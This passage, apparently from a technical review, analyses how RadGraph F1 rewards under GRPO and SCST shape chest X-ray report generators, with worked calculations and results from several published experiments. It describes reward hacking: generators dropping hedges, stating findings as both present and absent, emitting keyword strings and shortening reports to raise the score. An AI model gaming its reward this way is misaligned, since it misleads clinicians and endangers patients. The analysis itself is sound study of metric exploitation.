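The hedge has a positive expected reward, but the assertion's is more than twice as high. A generator that imitated radiologists perfectly would hedge in 30% of such cases, while one that always chose the statement with the highest expected reward would never hedge. Reinforcement learning pushes a generator towards never hedging because it moves probability towards the option with the highest expected reward. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) show this in a simple setting in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*. They used GRPO with two samples per question to train a language model to choose among four answers with fixed rewards of 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, and it ended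 up choosing the best answer every time. In the same way, a modestly higher reward for assertions can remove hedges altogether.

RadGraph F1 also rewards a generator for predicting the radiologist's degree of certainty, not for expressing its own. For example, a generator might be unable to tell whether a shadow is pneumonia, while any radiologist could. If half the reference reports for such images assert pneumonia, half deny it, and none hedge, "possible pneumonia" would accurately describe the generator's uncertainty but never match. Guessing either way would match half the time.

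Hedges can become less likely to raise the score as training goes on. Before Delbrouck and colleagues applied the reward, 13.5% of the words their generator wrote as uncertain matched the reference, which was above the break-even probability of 0.101. By the end of training, the partial score had risen to 0.347 and the break-even probability to 0.174. If the hedges had stayed as accurate as before, they would now have lowered the score, because the rest of the report had improved. This is consistent with the near-absence of uncertain observations in the trained generator's reports, but there are other possible explanations, such as how rarely the label occurs in the training data.

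The reward can also favour hedging, even when the generator could have made a firm diagnosis. This can happen where radiologists nearly always hedge in the same words, as they may for hazy shadows at the base of the lungs in a patient with a fever. "Pneumonia" labelled OBS-U can then be the most likely match to the reference report.

### Stating a finding as both present and absent

No version of the score penalises a report for contradicting itself, so a generator can cover both possibilities by reporting a finding as present and as absent. If the reference mentions the finding without hedging, one of the two entries is certain to match, and the other lowers the score only as much as any unmatched entity does.

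Let $q$ be the generator's confidence in the likelier polarity. After it has written that statement, the opposite one matches with probability $1-q$, so by the break-even rule the opposite statement pays if $1-q$ exceeds $F/2$. A single statement is better only if

$$q > 1 - \frac{F}{2}$$

where $F$ is the expected score with the single statement in place.

| Score $F$ | Match probability needed to add an entity | Confidence needed for one statement to beat both |
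|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 0.35 | 0.175 | 0.825 |
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The one-phrase reference "no pleural effusion" confirms the rule. A generated report scores 1.0 if it gets the polarity right and 0.5 if it gets it wrong. A report that states both "pleural effusion" and "no pleural effusion" contains three entities: "pleural", "effusion" as present and "effusion" as absent. Two of them match the reference's two, so the report scores 2 × 2 / (3 + 2), or 0.8. A single guess that is right with probability $q$ has an expected score of $0.5 + 0.5q$, which exceeds 0.8 only if $q$ is above 0.6. The formula gives the same threshold, since $1 - 0.8/2 = 0.6$. A generator that is right 55% of the time would average 0.775 by stating one polarity and 0.8 by stating both.

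The gain from contradiction is much smaller in a full report. Suppose the reference has 29 entities, including one for pneumothorax, and the generated report has 28 entities besides pneumothorax, 10 of which match. If the generator is 70% confident about whether pneumothorax is present, a single statement gives an expected score of 0.369, while reporting it as both present and absent gives 0.373.

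The advantage also shrinks if the radiologist may not have mentioned the finding. Let $t$ be the probability of a mention. The two polarities then match with probabilities $tq$ and $t(1-q)$, and both must exceed $F/2$ for the pair to be worth writing. These probabilities add up to $t$, so $t$ must be greater than $F$. At a score of $F = 0.35$, a contradiction is never worth writing for a finding that only a third of references mention. If half of them mention it, the contradiction is worth writing only when the confidence $q$ is below 0.65. The incentive is therefore strongest for the findings that radiologists mention most, such as effusions.

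A generator can produce the same two entries with sentences that read sensibly, which are harder to notice than a bare contradiction. "Small right effusion, no left effusion" supplies "effusion" under both labels, and "tiny apical pneumothorax, no large pneumothorax" does the same for "pneumothorax". One of the two entries then matches whether the radiologist reported the observation as present or absent, even if the generator picked the side or the size at random. Extra words such as "right", "left" or "tiny" have to match the radiologist's report separately, and the common ones often will.

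### How GRPO can reinforce a reversed finding

GRPO compares sampled reports as wholes, so the better-paid report can be the one with the more serious error. Suppose the reference has 29 entities, including "pneumothorax" as absent, and the generator samples two reports:

- Report A correctly denies the pneumothorax but replaces three of the radiologist's words with harmless synonyms. It matches 26 of 29 entities and scores 0.897.
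- Report B uses the radiologist's words throughout but asserts a pneumothorax. It matches 28 of 29 entities and scores 0.966.

The mean reward is 0.931 and the standard deviation is 0.034, so A gets an advantage of −1 and B gets +1. Gao and colleagues note that with two samples, dividing by the standard deviation leaves only the sign of the difference between the rewards. The update makes B's false "pneumothorax" and its well-matched vocabulary more likely, and A's correct "no pneumothorax" less likely.

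SCST ranks the two reports in the same order. If its baseline were the average of the two rewards, it would multiply the updates by −0.034 and +0.034, a smaller step in the same direction.

Training can still move the right way overall when one pair is misleading. Suppose the number of other mismatches varies between samples with a standard deviation of two entities, independently of polarity. Reversing the pneumothorax finding loses one entity match. Under a normal approximation, the report with the reversed finding then outscores the correct one in about 36% of pairs. The other 64% favor the correct polarity, so the generator still learns it over many groups, though differences in vocabulary obscure much of the signal.

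The reward can favor the wrong polarity on average if polarity is linked to vocabulary. When a patient has a chest tube, the radiologist usually describes its position, and a sampled report that also describes the tube may be more likely to assert a pneumothorax, the usual reason for such a tube. If the pneumothorax has since resolved, the matching words about the tube can outweigh the false assertion every time.

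A contradictory report can also get a positive advantage when samples are compared within a group. Suppose the reference says "no pleural effusion" and three sampled reports are right, wrong and contradictory, with scores of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.8. Their advantages are about +1.14, −1.30 and +0.16, so the contradictory report becomes slightly more likely. If the other two samples both assert an effusion, the scores are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, and the contradictory report's advantage is about +1.41.

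### When the reversed finding is the only difference

GRPO can also magnify the penalty for a reversal. Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning*, sample eight reports per image. Suppose that all eight are identical except that one drops the "no" before "pneumothorax". Its reward is only 0.034 lower than the others'. But *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a paper on recommender systems, shows that when one reward in a group of eight differs from seven equal ones, the advantages do not depend on the size of the difference. In this case they are −2.47 for the report with the reversal and +0.35 for each of the others, the same as if the seven had scored 1 and the eighth 0. (These figures use the sample standard deviation, which divides by seven instead of eight. The other version gives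 −2.65 and +0.38.)

The update also falls almost entirely on the word where the reports differ, and it strongly favours "no" there. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so their effects cancel on the earlier words that are the same in all eight reports.

However, the magnification applies equally to trivial differences. The odd report out would get the same −2.47 if it had "tiny" where the other seven had the radiologist's "small", or if it contained a correct denial in unusual wording that the extractor mislabelled. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) analyses this trade-off by splitting each reward into a true value and random noise. Dividing by the standard deviation gives every group the same weight, which helps when the differences in reward are reliable and harms when they are small and mostly noise. In the paper's experiments with finely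 graded, noisy rewards, dropping the division improved the results. RadGraph F1 is such a reward, because it takes many closely spaced values and depends on an extractor that makes errors.

Some variants of GRPO drop the division by the standard deviation. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that this division gives some prompts more weight than others without good reason, and the version without it is called Dr. GRPO. *EditGRPO* used this variant to compare several combinations of rewards, including a RadGraph reward. In the example with eight reports, the undivided advantages would be about −0.030 for the reversal and +0.004 for the others. A group with scores ranging from 0.2 to 0.6 would produce far larger updates, so the reversal would have little influence by comparison.

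*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) describes another variant, DAPO, which discards groups whose samples all have the same reward. RadGraph F1 can give a dangerous report and a harmless one the same score. If one sample asserts the pneumothorax and the other only replaces "small" with "tiny", both score 0.966. This pair provides no learning signal in ordinary GRPO, and DAPO removes it from the batch.

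GRPO can teach a generator polarity only if the reports sampled for an image differ in polarity. If every sampled report says "no pneumothorax", GRPO has no alternative to compare, so the generator keeps writing the phrase even for images where it is wrong. Partly for this reason, Lu and colleagues sample ten reports per image and favour training images for which the diagnoses in those reports vary.

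### What the calculation assumes

The break-even rule assumes that the generator has accurate estimates of how likely each statement is to match. In practice, a generator has to learn which statements raise its reward from sampled reports, and most of the differences above are smaller than 0.01, well within the variation that vocabulary causes. The rule is therefore most reliable for statements that appear in thousands of samples, such as common denials. It is least reliable for contradictions, because a generator that has learned to imitate radiologists seldom contradicts itself, and training cannot reinforce what the generator never samples. An overconfident generator would also miss the gain from a contradiction. If it assigns a probability of 0.9 to guesses that are right 70% of the time, it overestimates the expected reward of making a single statement.

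**Independent entities and a fixed reference length.** If the reference length is known, it does not matter whether matches tend to occur together, because the expected number of matches is still the sum of each entity's probability of matching. In practice, the length varies with the content. Reports on normal images are short and consist largely of denials, and a match raises the score more in a short report. Adding one matching entity raises a score of 0.35 by 0.079 if the two reports have 20 entities in total, and by 0.020 if they have 80.

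This shifts the threshold in opposite directions for denials and diseases. Suppose half the references are short and half are long, and the generator cannot predict which kind it will be scored against. Writing a denial that occurs only in short references raises the expected reward if its overall match probability is above 0.11, while a disease that occurs only in long references needs a probability above 0.43. In this case, the single threshold of 0.175 understates the incentive to write denials and overstates the incentive to speculate about disease.

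Entities also come in groups. A radiologist who reports an effusion usually gives its size and side, and a generator that has learned this pattern will add "small" and "left". If it gets those wrong, the average match probability of the phrase may fall below the threshold, even though "effusion" alone would have raised the reward.

The simple score does not reward fluency, so the output that maximizes it is a list of likely entities without grammar. In *REVA-PO*, a keyword string that begins "lungs lungs clear clear" scores 0.750, while the readable report scores 0.500. The string contains "no" several times, but a reader could not tell which findings are negated.

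For this reason, Delbrouck and colleagues gave the RadGraph score a weight of only 0.495. They gave BERTScore the same weight and assigned the remaining 0.01 to the original training objective of imitating reports. Both additions help discourage piling up denials or contradictions, since the extra sentences resemble nothing in the reference. They do less to discourage dropping a hedge, because "possible pneumonia" and "pneumonia" are similar texts.

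Other additions don't change how the reward treats polarity. *Enhancing Visual Reasoning in Chest X-Ray Report Generation Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes its RadGraph reward depend on whether the generator has located the anatomical regions correctly, but a generator can locate the lung correctly and still be wrong about whether there is a pneumothorax.

Many GRPO systems also subtract a KL penalty for moving away from the starting generator. Since the starting generator hedges at least occasionally, the penalty works against the loss of hedges, but it protects them only where rewards keep their original scale. In theory, with a penalty weight of $\beta$, a difference of $\Delta$ in expected reward multiplies the odds of the higher-reward wording over the other by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. In the pneumonia example, the assertion's expected reward is 0.005 higher than the hedge's. With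 $\beta$ at 0.01, the value that Gundersen and colleagues use, the assertion's odds would rise by a factor of only about 1.7, and hedges would survive. But GRPO divides rewards by the group's standard deviation before applying the penalty. If that standard deviation is 0.05, the difference becomes about 0.1 and the factor is roughly 26,000.

The break-even rule also does not determine how long reports will become. When Gundersen and colleagues used the complete score as the only reward, the average report shrank from 207 characters to 93, although a low score means a low threshold, which would seem to favour longer reports. The rule can explain this only if most of the dropped statements had less than about a one in ten chance of matching, which is possible because the complete score's tuples are harder to match. Their objective also divides each report's update by its length, so each word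 of a short, high-reward report gets a larger update than each word of a long one.

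## What happened when generators were trained on RadGraph rewards

Delbrouck and colleagues ran the first training experiment with a RadGraph reward in 2022 and reported its effect on each label. The generator's denials matched the reference more often, and it recovered nearly twice as many of the observations that radiologists had called present, but uncertain observations disappeared from its reports. Later studies trained far larger generators but evaluated them mainly with overall scores, which do not separate these three effects.

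### The 2022 experiment

The generator had only 25.8 million parameters. An image network turned the X-ray into 49 feature vectors, and a one-layer language model wrote the findings section from them. The generator received neither the indication nor an earlier image, so it had no basis for stating why the X-ray was taken or what had changed over time.

The generator first learned to imitate 152,173 MIMIC-CXR reports. Delbrouck and colleagues then used SCST to train it on RadGraph F1 and BERTScore in equal parts, plus a trace of the imitation objective. One pass through the data took 7 to 10 hours in this second stage, compared with 50 minutes for imitation. They ran it with each of the three versions of RadGraph F1 and tested the generators on 2,347 MIMIC-CXR reports:

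| Training | Simple | Partial | Complete | fact_ENT | fact_ENTNLI | CheXbert F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 23.0 | 20.2 | 15.3 | 28.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 |
| Simple score as reward | 36.8 | 32.5 | 21.5 | 41.2 | 42.7 | 59.4 |
| Partial score as reward | 37.1 | 34.7 | 23.5 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 62.2 |
| Complete score as reward | 35.4 | 31.6 | 23.8 | 41.8 | 40.9 | 51.4 |

CheXbert is a language model that labels 14 conditions in a report. The F1 in the table covers five of them: atelectasis, cardiomegaly, consolidation, edema and pleural effusion. It excludes pneumothorax and pneumonia.

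All three rewards raised every score in the table, and the partial version did best on every score except the complete one. Delbrouck and colleagues suspect that the complete version is too strict to learn from. Of the 24,818 relations the generator wrote, 5,071 matched in both type and target. Under the partial version's looser test, 9,974 of 25,769 matched.

The generator also improved on Open-i, a set of Indiana reports it never saw in training. Its partial score there rose from 26.4 to 41.2, so it had learned more than one hospital's reporting habits.

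However, every run also used BERTScore, and Delbrouck and colleagues did not report a run with BERTScore alone. The table therefore shows the effect of the combined rewards, and RadGraph F1 may account for only part of it.

### Indirect evidence about contradictions

Two scores in the table are relevant to negation. fact_ENT compares only medical terms, while fact_ENTNLI also withholds credit from statements that contradict the reference. If a generator learned which findings to mention but not whether to report them as present or absent, fact_ENT would rise faster than fact_ENTNLI.

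When Miura and colleagues trained their generator on fact_ENT, fact_ENT rose by 12.2 points and fact_ENTNLI by only 10.4, according to figures that Delbrouck and colleagues cite. With the simple RadGraph score as the reward, fact_ENT rose by 13.2 points and fact_ENTNLI by 15.9.

The comparison suggests that a generator learns something about polarity from a reward that checks labels. BERTScore probably does not explain the difference, because Delbrouck and colleagues took their reward mix from the earlier work. But the two teams used different generators, and fact_ENTNLI can also rise because the generated report paraphrases the reference better. The inference model used to compute fact_ENTNLI also makes many errors.

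### What changed for each label

Delbrouck and colleagues also checked, label by label, which words in reports from the generator trained on the partial score matched words in the reference reports. The precision and recall percentages below are theirs, and the last two columns are calculated from them.

| Label | Precision, before and after | Recall, before and after | Words per 100 in the reference, before | Words per 100 in the reference, after |
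|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANAT-DP | 29.7, 38.0 | 23.6, 45.5 | 79 | 120 |
| OBS-DP | 26.6, 33.6 | 15.7, 29.8 | 59 | 89 |
| OBS-DA | 29.8, 49.5 | 48.4, 47.3 | 162 | 96 |
| OBS-U | 13.5, 0.0 | 3.0, 0.0 | 22 | about 0 |

Recall divided by precision is the ratio of generated words to reference words. The result agrees with the paper's count of anatomy terms, which the trained generator wrote 20% more of than the radiologists did.

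After training by imitation alone, the generator denied findings far too often. It wrote about 162 words labeled absent for every 100 in the reference reports, even though its median report was 25% shorter than the radiologists'. After reward training, it wrote about 96 for every 100, and its median report was only 7% shorter.

This reduction removed almost no matches, since recall fell by just 1.1 points. Unmatched absent words fell from about 114 to 48 per 100 absent words in the reference. One of the paper's two sample cases shows the sort of denial that disappeared. The patient's pulmonary edema had worsened, but the imitation-trained generator's whole report was one sentence saying there was no significant interval change.

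This result does not necessarily contradict the prediction that common denials raise the reward even without evidence from the image. The break-even match rate rose from about 10% to 17% as this generator trained. For every 100 absent words in the reference, training removed a net 67 from the generated reports and lost only one match. If those removals were simple deletions, the deleted words had matched less than 2% of the time, which is below that rate, so dropping them would have raised the reward. The remaining denials matched 49.5% of the time on average, but this average does not show whether the least reliable of them were still written without evidence from the image.

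The higher precision also does not show that the denials became safer. An unmatched absent word may come from a false denial, a true denial that the radiologist left out, or a harmless phrase such as "no interval change". More than half of the absent words in the reference reports still had no match.

The paper also doesn't report how many reversals occurred, where the generator used the radiologist's word with the opposite polarity. These are the most dangerous errors. One sentence attributes most missed entities to words that were absent from the generated report, which could mean that reversals were rare.

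**Assertions.** The generator wrote about 50% more present words than before, and their precision rose. Nearly half of the net increase came from words that matched the reference, well above the threshold. But unmatched present words also increased, from about 43 to 59 per 100 present words in the reference. Some of these will be invented findings, and others will be harmless descriptions such as "unchanged".

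The rise in CheXbert F1 from 44.8 to 62.2 suggests, but does not prove, that the generator had become better at recognising disease in the image. The same break-even rule applies to CheXbert F1, so a generator can also raise it by asserting common conditions more freely.

Precision for "located at" links improved less, from 14.2% to 18.3%, so more than four in five still failed to match the radiologist's report. A generated report could match the radiologist's word "effusion" but put the effusion on the wrong side.

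Imitation training had already removed most hedges, leaving about 22 uncertain words for every 100 in the reference reports. After reward training, precision and recall for uncertain words were both zero. About 30% of the words the radiologists had hedged appeared as firm statements. Delbrouck and colleagues do not say how many became assertions and how many became denials, although a false alarm and a false reassurance would affect the patient differently.

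### Why the uncertain observations disappeared

The loss of hedges is what the reward's incentives predict, but several other explanations fit the same result.

The first is rarity. Radiologists use the uncertain label least of all, so SCST seldom samples a hedge that matches. Before reward training, the generator produced only about three matching uncertain words for every 100 in the reference, which left very little for the reward to reinforce. Rarity explains why hedges were scarce after imitation, but does not by itself explain why they disappeared during the second stage.

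Weak evidence in the image may also have contributed. Radiologists often hedge because of what they know about the patient, but this generator had only the image. In the paper's other sample case, the imitation-trained generator wrote that pneumonia would have to be considered "in the appropriate clinical setting", although it had no clinical information and the radiologist had not mentioned pneumonia. The reward-trained generator left out this hedge, which improved the report. It also left out some invented findings, and the partial score rose from 26.0% to 52.6%.

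The trained generator may still have assigned some probability to hedges that never appeared in its test reports. Delbrouck and colleagues produced those reports with beam search, which keeps the three most probable partial reports at each step. If the generator gave "pneumonia" a probability of 0.6 and "possible pneumonia" 0.3, beam search would usually output "pneumonia".

The second stage also reduced the weight of imitation to 0.01, added BERTScore, which hardly penalises omitting the word "possible", and relied on an extractor that often mislabels uncertain wording. Any of these could have contributed.

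Recall of the "suggestive of" relation, which links an observation to a suspected diagnosis, also fell, from 2.1% to 0.1%. The generator almost stopped writing inferences from one finding to another, whether or not they were hedged. This suggests a general loss of rare constructions and not only a penalty on doubt. However, the generator kept writing absent observations, which are also a minority. The most direct test of whether RadGraph F1 was responsible would be to train with BERTScore alone and analyse the results by label.

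### A contradictory report and a comparison by radiologists

In the edema case, the reward-trained generator wrote the self-contradicting report described earlier, which asserts a small right pleural effusion and then denies any effusion. This report was much fuller than the one-sentence denial. The radiologist had described worsening edema, a moderate right pleural effusion that had increased slightly, and a small left one. The generated report did not mention edema. Its partial score was 22.2%, compared with zero for the imitation-trained generator's report.

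CheXbert assigns one label per condition, and the labels listed for this report do not include pleural effusion. RadGraph F1, however, can still give credit for the asserted effusion.

A contradiction like this can increase the reward when a generator is uncertain whether a finding is present or absent. But one example does not show that the reward caused the contradiction, because the generator may have joined a sentence about this patient to a stock sentence learned by imitation. Delbrouck and colleagues describe their two examples as cherry-picked and do not report how often contradictions occurred before or after training.

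They also asked two radiologists to compare reports for up to 100 images. Each pair had one report from the generator trained on the partial score and one from Miura and colleagues' generator, which was trained on fact_ENTNLI. The radiologists rated each pair from −2 to 2, considering correctness, completeness and any contradiction within a report. On average, both preferred the RadGraph-trained generator, although Delbrouck and colleagues acknowledge that its reports were not systematically better.

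This comparison provides little evidence about negation. A single rating covered all three criteria, so it is unclear whether the preferred reports contradicted themselves less often. Only five of the 100 studies were labeled "No Finding", so the radiologists saw few normal images, whose reports consist mostly of denials. Both generators were trained with reinforcement learning, so the ratings do not show whether reward training improved on imitation.

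### RadGraph F1 as the only reward

Gundersen and colleagues tested RadGraph F1 without BERTScore in December 2025. They fine-tuned Qwen3-VL, a general image-and-language model with about 8 billion parameters, on more than a million image-text pairs, each with a single frontal chest X-ray. They then ran GRPO on the resulting model separately with each of four rewards. Each run lasted 300 steps, with 512 prompts per step.

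The rewards were RadGraph F1, BERTScore, GLEU and RadCliQ. GLEU counts the word sequences that two reports share. RadCliQ combines RadGraph F1, BERTScore, BLEU and the similarity of the two reports' CheXbert representations.

| Reward | RadGraph F1 | CheXbert F1 | GREEN | BERTScore | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 19.0 | 49.0 | 29.1 | 53.3 | 207 |
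| RadGraph F1 | 20.1 | 34.1 | 23.5 | 48.8 | 93 |
| BERTScore | 23.9 | 56.5 | 33.1 | 61.6 | 206 |
| GLEU | 25.3 | 56.0 | 33.7 | 59.2 | 209 |
| RadCliQ | 25.8 | 57.0 | 32.7 | 59.2 | 171 |

The RadGraph reward improved RadGraph F1 but worsened every other measure of quality. It also raised RadGraph F1 less than the other three rewards did, partly because training used the complete version of the score and evaluation used the partial one. The complete version may have risen more. Gundersen and colleagues see "strong signs of reward hacking" in the short reports.

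A rough calculation shows how the score could rise while the reports got worse. Suppose the starting reports contained as many entities as the references, and the number of entities fell in proportion to length. Precision would then have risen from 19% to about 32%, while the number of matches fell by almost a quarter. The dropped entities would have matched only about 8% of the time, slightly below the break-even probability of about 10%, so cutting them would raise F1 a little even though the reports contained fewer correct statements.

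Gundersen and colleagues give no results by label, so it is unclear which findings the generator cut. A report of 93 characters has room for little more than "The lungs are clear. There is no pleural effusion or pneumothorax. Heart size is normal." The generator may have kept stock denials like these and dropped the diseases, or kept the obvious diseases and dropped the denials. CheXbert F1 fell by 15 points, and its average over the 14 labels, which weights rare and common conditions equally, fell from 30.5 to 18.4. These drops suggest that the generator left out some statements about disease. The experiment is strong evidence against using the complete score alone, but it does not show how the reward affects denials and hedges.

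In the 2022 experiment, reward training made reports longer. The difference is probably not due to the complete score alone, because Delbrouck and colleagues also used that score as a reward, together with BERTScore, and CheXbert F1 rose from 44.8 to 51.4. BERTScore may have kept the reports from getting shorter. The training methods also differed, as did the starting points, since the 2022 generator's reports were too short before reward training.

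In the GRPO experiments, using BERTScore as the only reward raised RadGraph F1 by 4.9 points and CheXbert F1 by 7.5. Some of the improvement in 2022, including some of the improvement in denials, may likewise have come from BERTScore, which makes the missing control in that experiment more important.

*REVA-PO* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Training the generator with RadGraph F1 as the reward improved that score, but the generator did clearly worse on other language and clinical measures than when it was trained on BLEU-4. The supplement attributes this to the weakness described earlier, that a string of keywords can outscore a readable report. In its example, the keyword string has the higher RadGraph F1, but its BLEU score is 0.029, compared with 0.167 for the readable report.

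The string shows that the score permits such output, but *REVA-PO* does not state that a trained generator wrote it. Delbrouck and colleagues gave a similar string in 2022 as their reason for adding BERTScore, also without saying that a generator had produced it. In the experiment by Gundersen and colleagues, the documented failure was that the generator wrote short reports. Their KL penalty may have prevented lists of keywords by keeping the generator close to its fluent starting point.

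The final *REVA-PO* generator was trained with BLEU-4 as its reward, not RadGraph F1, but reinforcement learning still raised its RadGraph F1 from 0.220 to 0.246. In one published sample, the report generated after this training still describes an opacity as "concerning for pneumonia", as the radiologist did. In the same sample, "no large pleural effusion" became "no pleural effusion", a firmer denial. Hedges can therefore remain after reinforcement learning with a different reward and a larger generator, though a single sample does not show how many do.

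The clinical measure in *REVA-PO* counts a positive finding as 1 and negative, uncertain and unmentioned findings all as 0. A generator could therefore report every uncertain finding as negative, or omit every negative finding, without changing its score on this measure. The main results give RadGraph F1 as a single number, which cannot distinguish these changes either.

### RadGraph F1 as part of a larger reward

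Most recent systems combine RadGraph F1 with other scores. *EditGRPO* (2025) adds up three without weights:

$$R = \text{RadGraph F1} + \text{CheXbert F1} + \text{RaTEScore}$$

The CheXbert term pools all 14 labels before computing F1, and RaTEScore is the score by Zhao and colleagues that recognises synonyms. The generator is a version of Qwen2.5-VL with 3 billion parameters. On MIMIC-CXR, the reward changed its parts unevenly:

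| Training | RadGraph F1 | CheXbert F1 | RaTEScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.294 | 0.514 | 0.543 |
| Imitation, then GRPO | 0.296 | 0.478 | 0.541 |
| Imitation, then Dr. GRPO | 0.296 | 0.547 | 0.546 |
| Imitation, then EditGRPO | 0.284 | 0.559 | 0.571 |

RadGraph F1 made up one third of the reward but barely changed, and its small drop under EditGRPO is not statistically significant. On RexGradient, a second large collection, it fell from 0.329 to 0.299. *EditGRPO* attributes this to the score's sensitivity to exact wording, which imitation training favours.

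The spread of the three scores may be another reason, because the score that varies most between the reports sampled for one image has the most influence on an unweighted sum. *REVA-PO* sampled four reports per image and found that an F1 based on disease labels varied widely, while RadGraph F1 was fairly stable. If the same is true here, the CheXbert score decided most of the comparisons, and the label on any single entity had very little effect on training.

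GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation and Dr. GRPO does not, so their rows also bear on the effect of that division. CheXbert F1 was 0.069 higher with Dr. GRPO than with ordinary GRPO, but RadGraph F1 was the same. The division can magnify the effect of a single reversed finding, so it might have helped with polarity. RadGraph F1 shows no sign of that, but it is averaged over whole reports and would barely change if polarity had improved.

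EditGRPO also trains the generator on negation more directly. Half of the reports in each group are copies that a program has edited using the radiologist's report. If a generated sentence and a reference sentence differ on whether a finding is present, the program can replace the generated sentence with the radiologist's. Any improvement in polarity could therefore come from these edits rather than from the RadGraph term. The edits don't correct hedges, because the default program only distinguishes presence from absence and the RadGraph-based alternative excludes uncertain entities.

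A reward ablation on the Indiana reports comes closer to isolating the effect of RadGraph F1. With only RaTEScore and RadGraph F1 in the reward, the CheXbert score averaged over all 14 labels fell from 5.3% to 3.6%. Adding the CheXbert term raised it to 6.1%. Rewards that compare entities did not improve the generator's detection of rarer diseases, at least on a collection where most images are normal. But the published discussion treats the two entity-based scores together, and these percentages are so low that a few reports could account for the difference.

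*EditGRPO* also describes something close to the predicted habit of routine denial. When the generator skipped the imitation stage, GRPO led it to produce generic "no finding" statements. The paper attributes this to normal images far outnumbering abnormal ones, which makes a generic normal report a safe choice. However, that generator reached a RadGraph F1 of only 0.091, so the habit was not an effective way to exploit the score. It looks more like a failure to explore, in which nearly all the sampled reports were alike and GRPO had no better report to reinforce. The published results do not separate negated from uncertain entities, so they do not show whether the problem persists in a milder form after imitation.

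*Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* uses the mean of the three RadGraph versions as its reward. Averaging them changes how much relations count, but it doesn't treat a hedged finding as any closer to an asserted one.

UniRG-CXR, a Microsoft system, uses the broadest mixture of rewards. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning* and trained it on more than 560,000 studies from over 80 institutions. Its composite reward follows RadCliQ and includes BLEU, BERTScore, RadGraph F1 and SembScore, which compares the CheXbert representations of the generated and reference reports. A second training stage, with a KL penalty, aims to reduce clinical errors as counted by CheXprompt, which uses a large language model.

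Liu and colleagues compared training on this mixture with training on individual scores from the same starting point. The mixture gave more balanced gains and the best RadCliQ result. This is weak evidence about RadGraph F1 because the mixture was designed to improve RadCliQ. Training on the mixture without RadGraph F1 would show what the entity labels contribute.

Another ablation, in which Liu and colleagues left CheXprompt out of the reward, is more informative. The number of clinical errors per report fluctuated during training without CheXprompt but fell steadily when it was included. The remaining scores, including RadGraph F1, were apparently not enough to reduce errors on their own. Part of the difference is expected because CheXprompt was also used to count the errors. The total also does not show how many of the errors were reversed findings.

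Four radiologists also rated UniRG-CXR against three other systems. They could see the X-rays, so they could recognise a true denial even if the original radiologist had not written it, which RadGraph F1 cannot do. They gave UniRG-CXR the highest ratings and found the fewest significant errors in its reports. However, the study compared whole systems with different training data, so it does not isolate the effect of the reward. The radiologists sorted errors into false predictions and omissions, and a report that denies a visible pneumothorax could fall under either heading. They had no separate category for findings stated with too much or too little certainty.

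## Whether the penalty matches the seriousness of the error

A reward that lowers the score for every error can still teach the wrong priorities if trivial errors lower it more than dangerous ones do. Calling a penalty proportionate can mean three different things, each of which gives a test:

- Severity: a more harmful error costs more than a less harmful one.
- Wording: an error costs the same however the reports word the finding.
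- Ordering: no wrong answer scores higher than a right one.

### Four errors under the three tests

The table shows how much each of four errors lowers the simple score of a report that has 29 entities and otherwise matches the reference. Except where stated, the words involved are assumed not to occur elsewhere in the reports.

| Error | Loss in a short wording | Loss in another wording |
|---|---|---|
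| Missed pneumothorax | 0.018 if the reference has "pneumothorax" | 0.074 if it has "small left apical pneumothorax" |
| Invented pneumothorax | 0.017 for "pneumothorax" | 0.065 for "small left apical pneumothorax" |
| Lost hedge | 0.034 if "possible pneumonia" becomes "pneumonia" | 0.069 if "possible supervening pneumonia" becomes "supervening pneumonia" |
| Changed adjective | 0.034 if "small" becomes "tiny" | 0.017 if "small" also describes another finding in both reports |

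In the short wordings, the score's penalties don't match the seriousness of the errors. Most doctors would presumably rank the missed pneumothorax as the most serious error and the change from "small" to "tiny" as the least serious, but the change of adjective lowers the score about twice as much. Baharoon and colleagues contrast a missed pneumothorax with missed calcification of the aorta, which they regard as an expected, harmless finding in a 75-year-old. "Aortic calcification" has two entities, so leaving it out lowers the score by 0.036, about twice the loss for leaving out "pneumothorax". The penalties are in the right order in one comparison: denying a real pneumothorax, which is worse for the patient than not mentioning it, lowers the score by 0.034 instead of 0.018.

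The second column shows that the penalty wrongly depends on wording. The penalty for missing a pneumothorax is four times as large if the radiologist described its size and position. That is reasonable for a measure of completeness, because the longer phrase contains more information, but the patient has the same untreated pneumothorax in both cases. When the generator invents a pneumothorax, the penalty depends on the generator's own wording, and a vague invention receives about a quarter of the penalty for a detailed one.

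On the ordering test, an exact copy of the radiologist's phrase always scores 1, and no wrong answer can beat that. But the generator never sees the phrase, and a correct answer in other words can lose to a wrong one in the radiologist's words. These are simple scores for single phrases:

| Reference | Wrong answer | Correct answer in other words |
|---|---|---|
| small left apical pneumothorax | no left apical pneumothorax: 0.57 | tiny pneumothorax at the left lung apex: 0.44 |
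| no pleural effusion or pneumothorax | pleural effusion and pneumothorax: 0.33 | no fluid or air in the pleural space: 0.29 |
| possible right lower lobe pneumonia | right lower lobe pneumonia: 0.75 | possible infection at the right lung base: 0.25 |
| mild cardiomegaly | severe cardiomegaly: 0.50 | mildly enlarged heart: 0 |

The right-hand phrases are not perfect equivalents of the originals, but a doctor would act on them in much the same way. I don't expect a generator trained on MIMIC-CXR to write "fluid or air in the pleural space" often, so the second row matters less in practice than the others.

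Baharoon and colleagues' 30 test cases include three each on clinical significance, paraphrase, false findings and partial credit. RadGraph F1 passed none of the cases on clinical significance, one on paraphrase, one on false findings and two on partial credit. Three cases per group are too few to estimate a failure rate. When the radiologists judged two reports equivalent, a metric passed only if it gave them scores within 0.01 of each other. In a report with N entities, one synonym lowers the simple score by 1/N, so two equivalent reports that differ by a single synonym pass only if they have at least 100 entities.

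### Six radiologists and 200 pairs of reports

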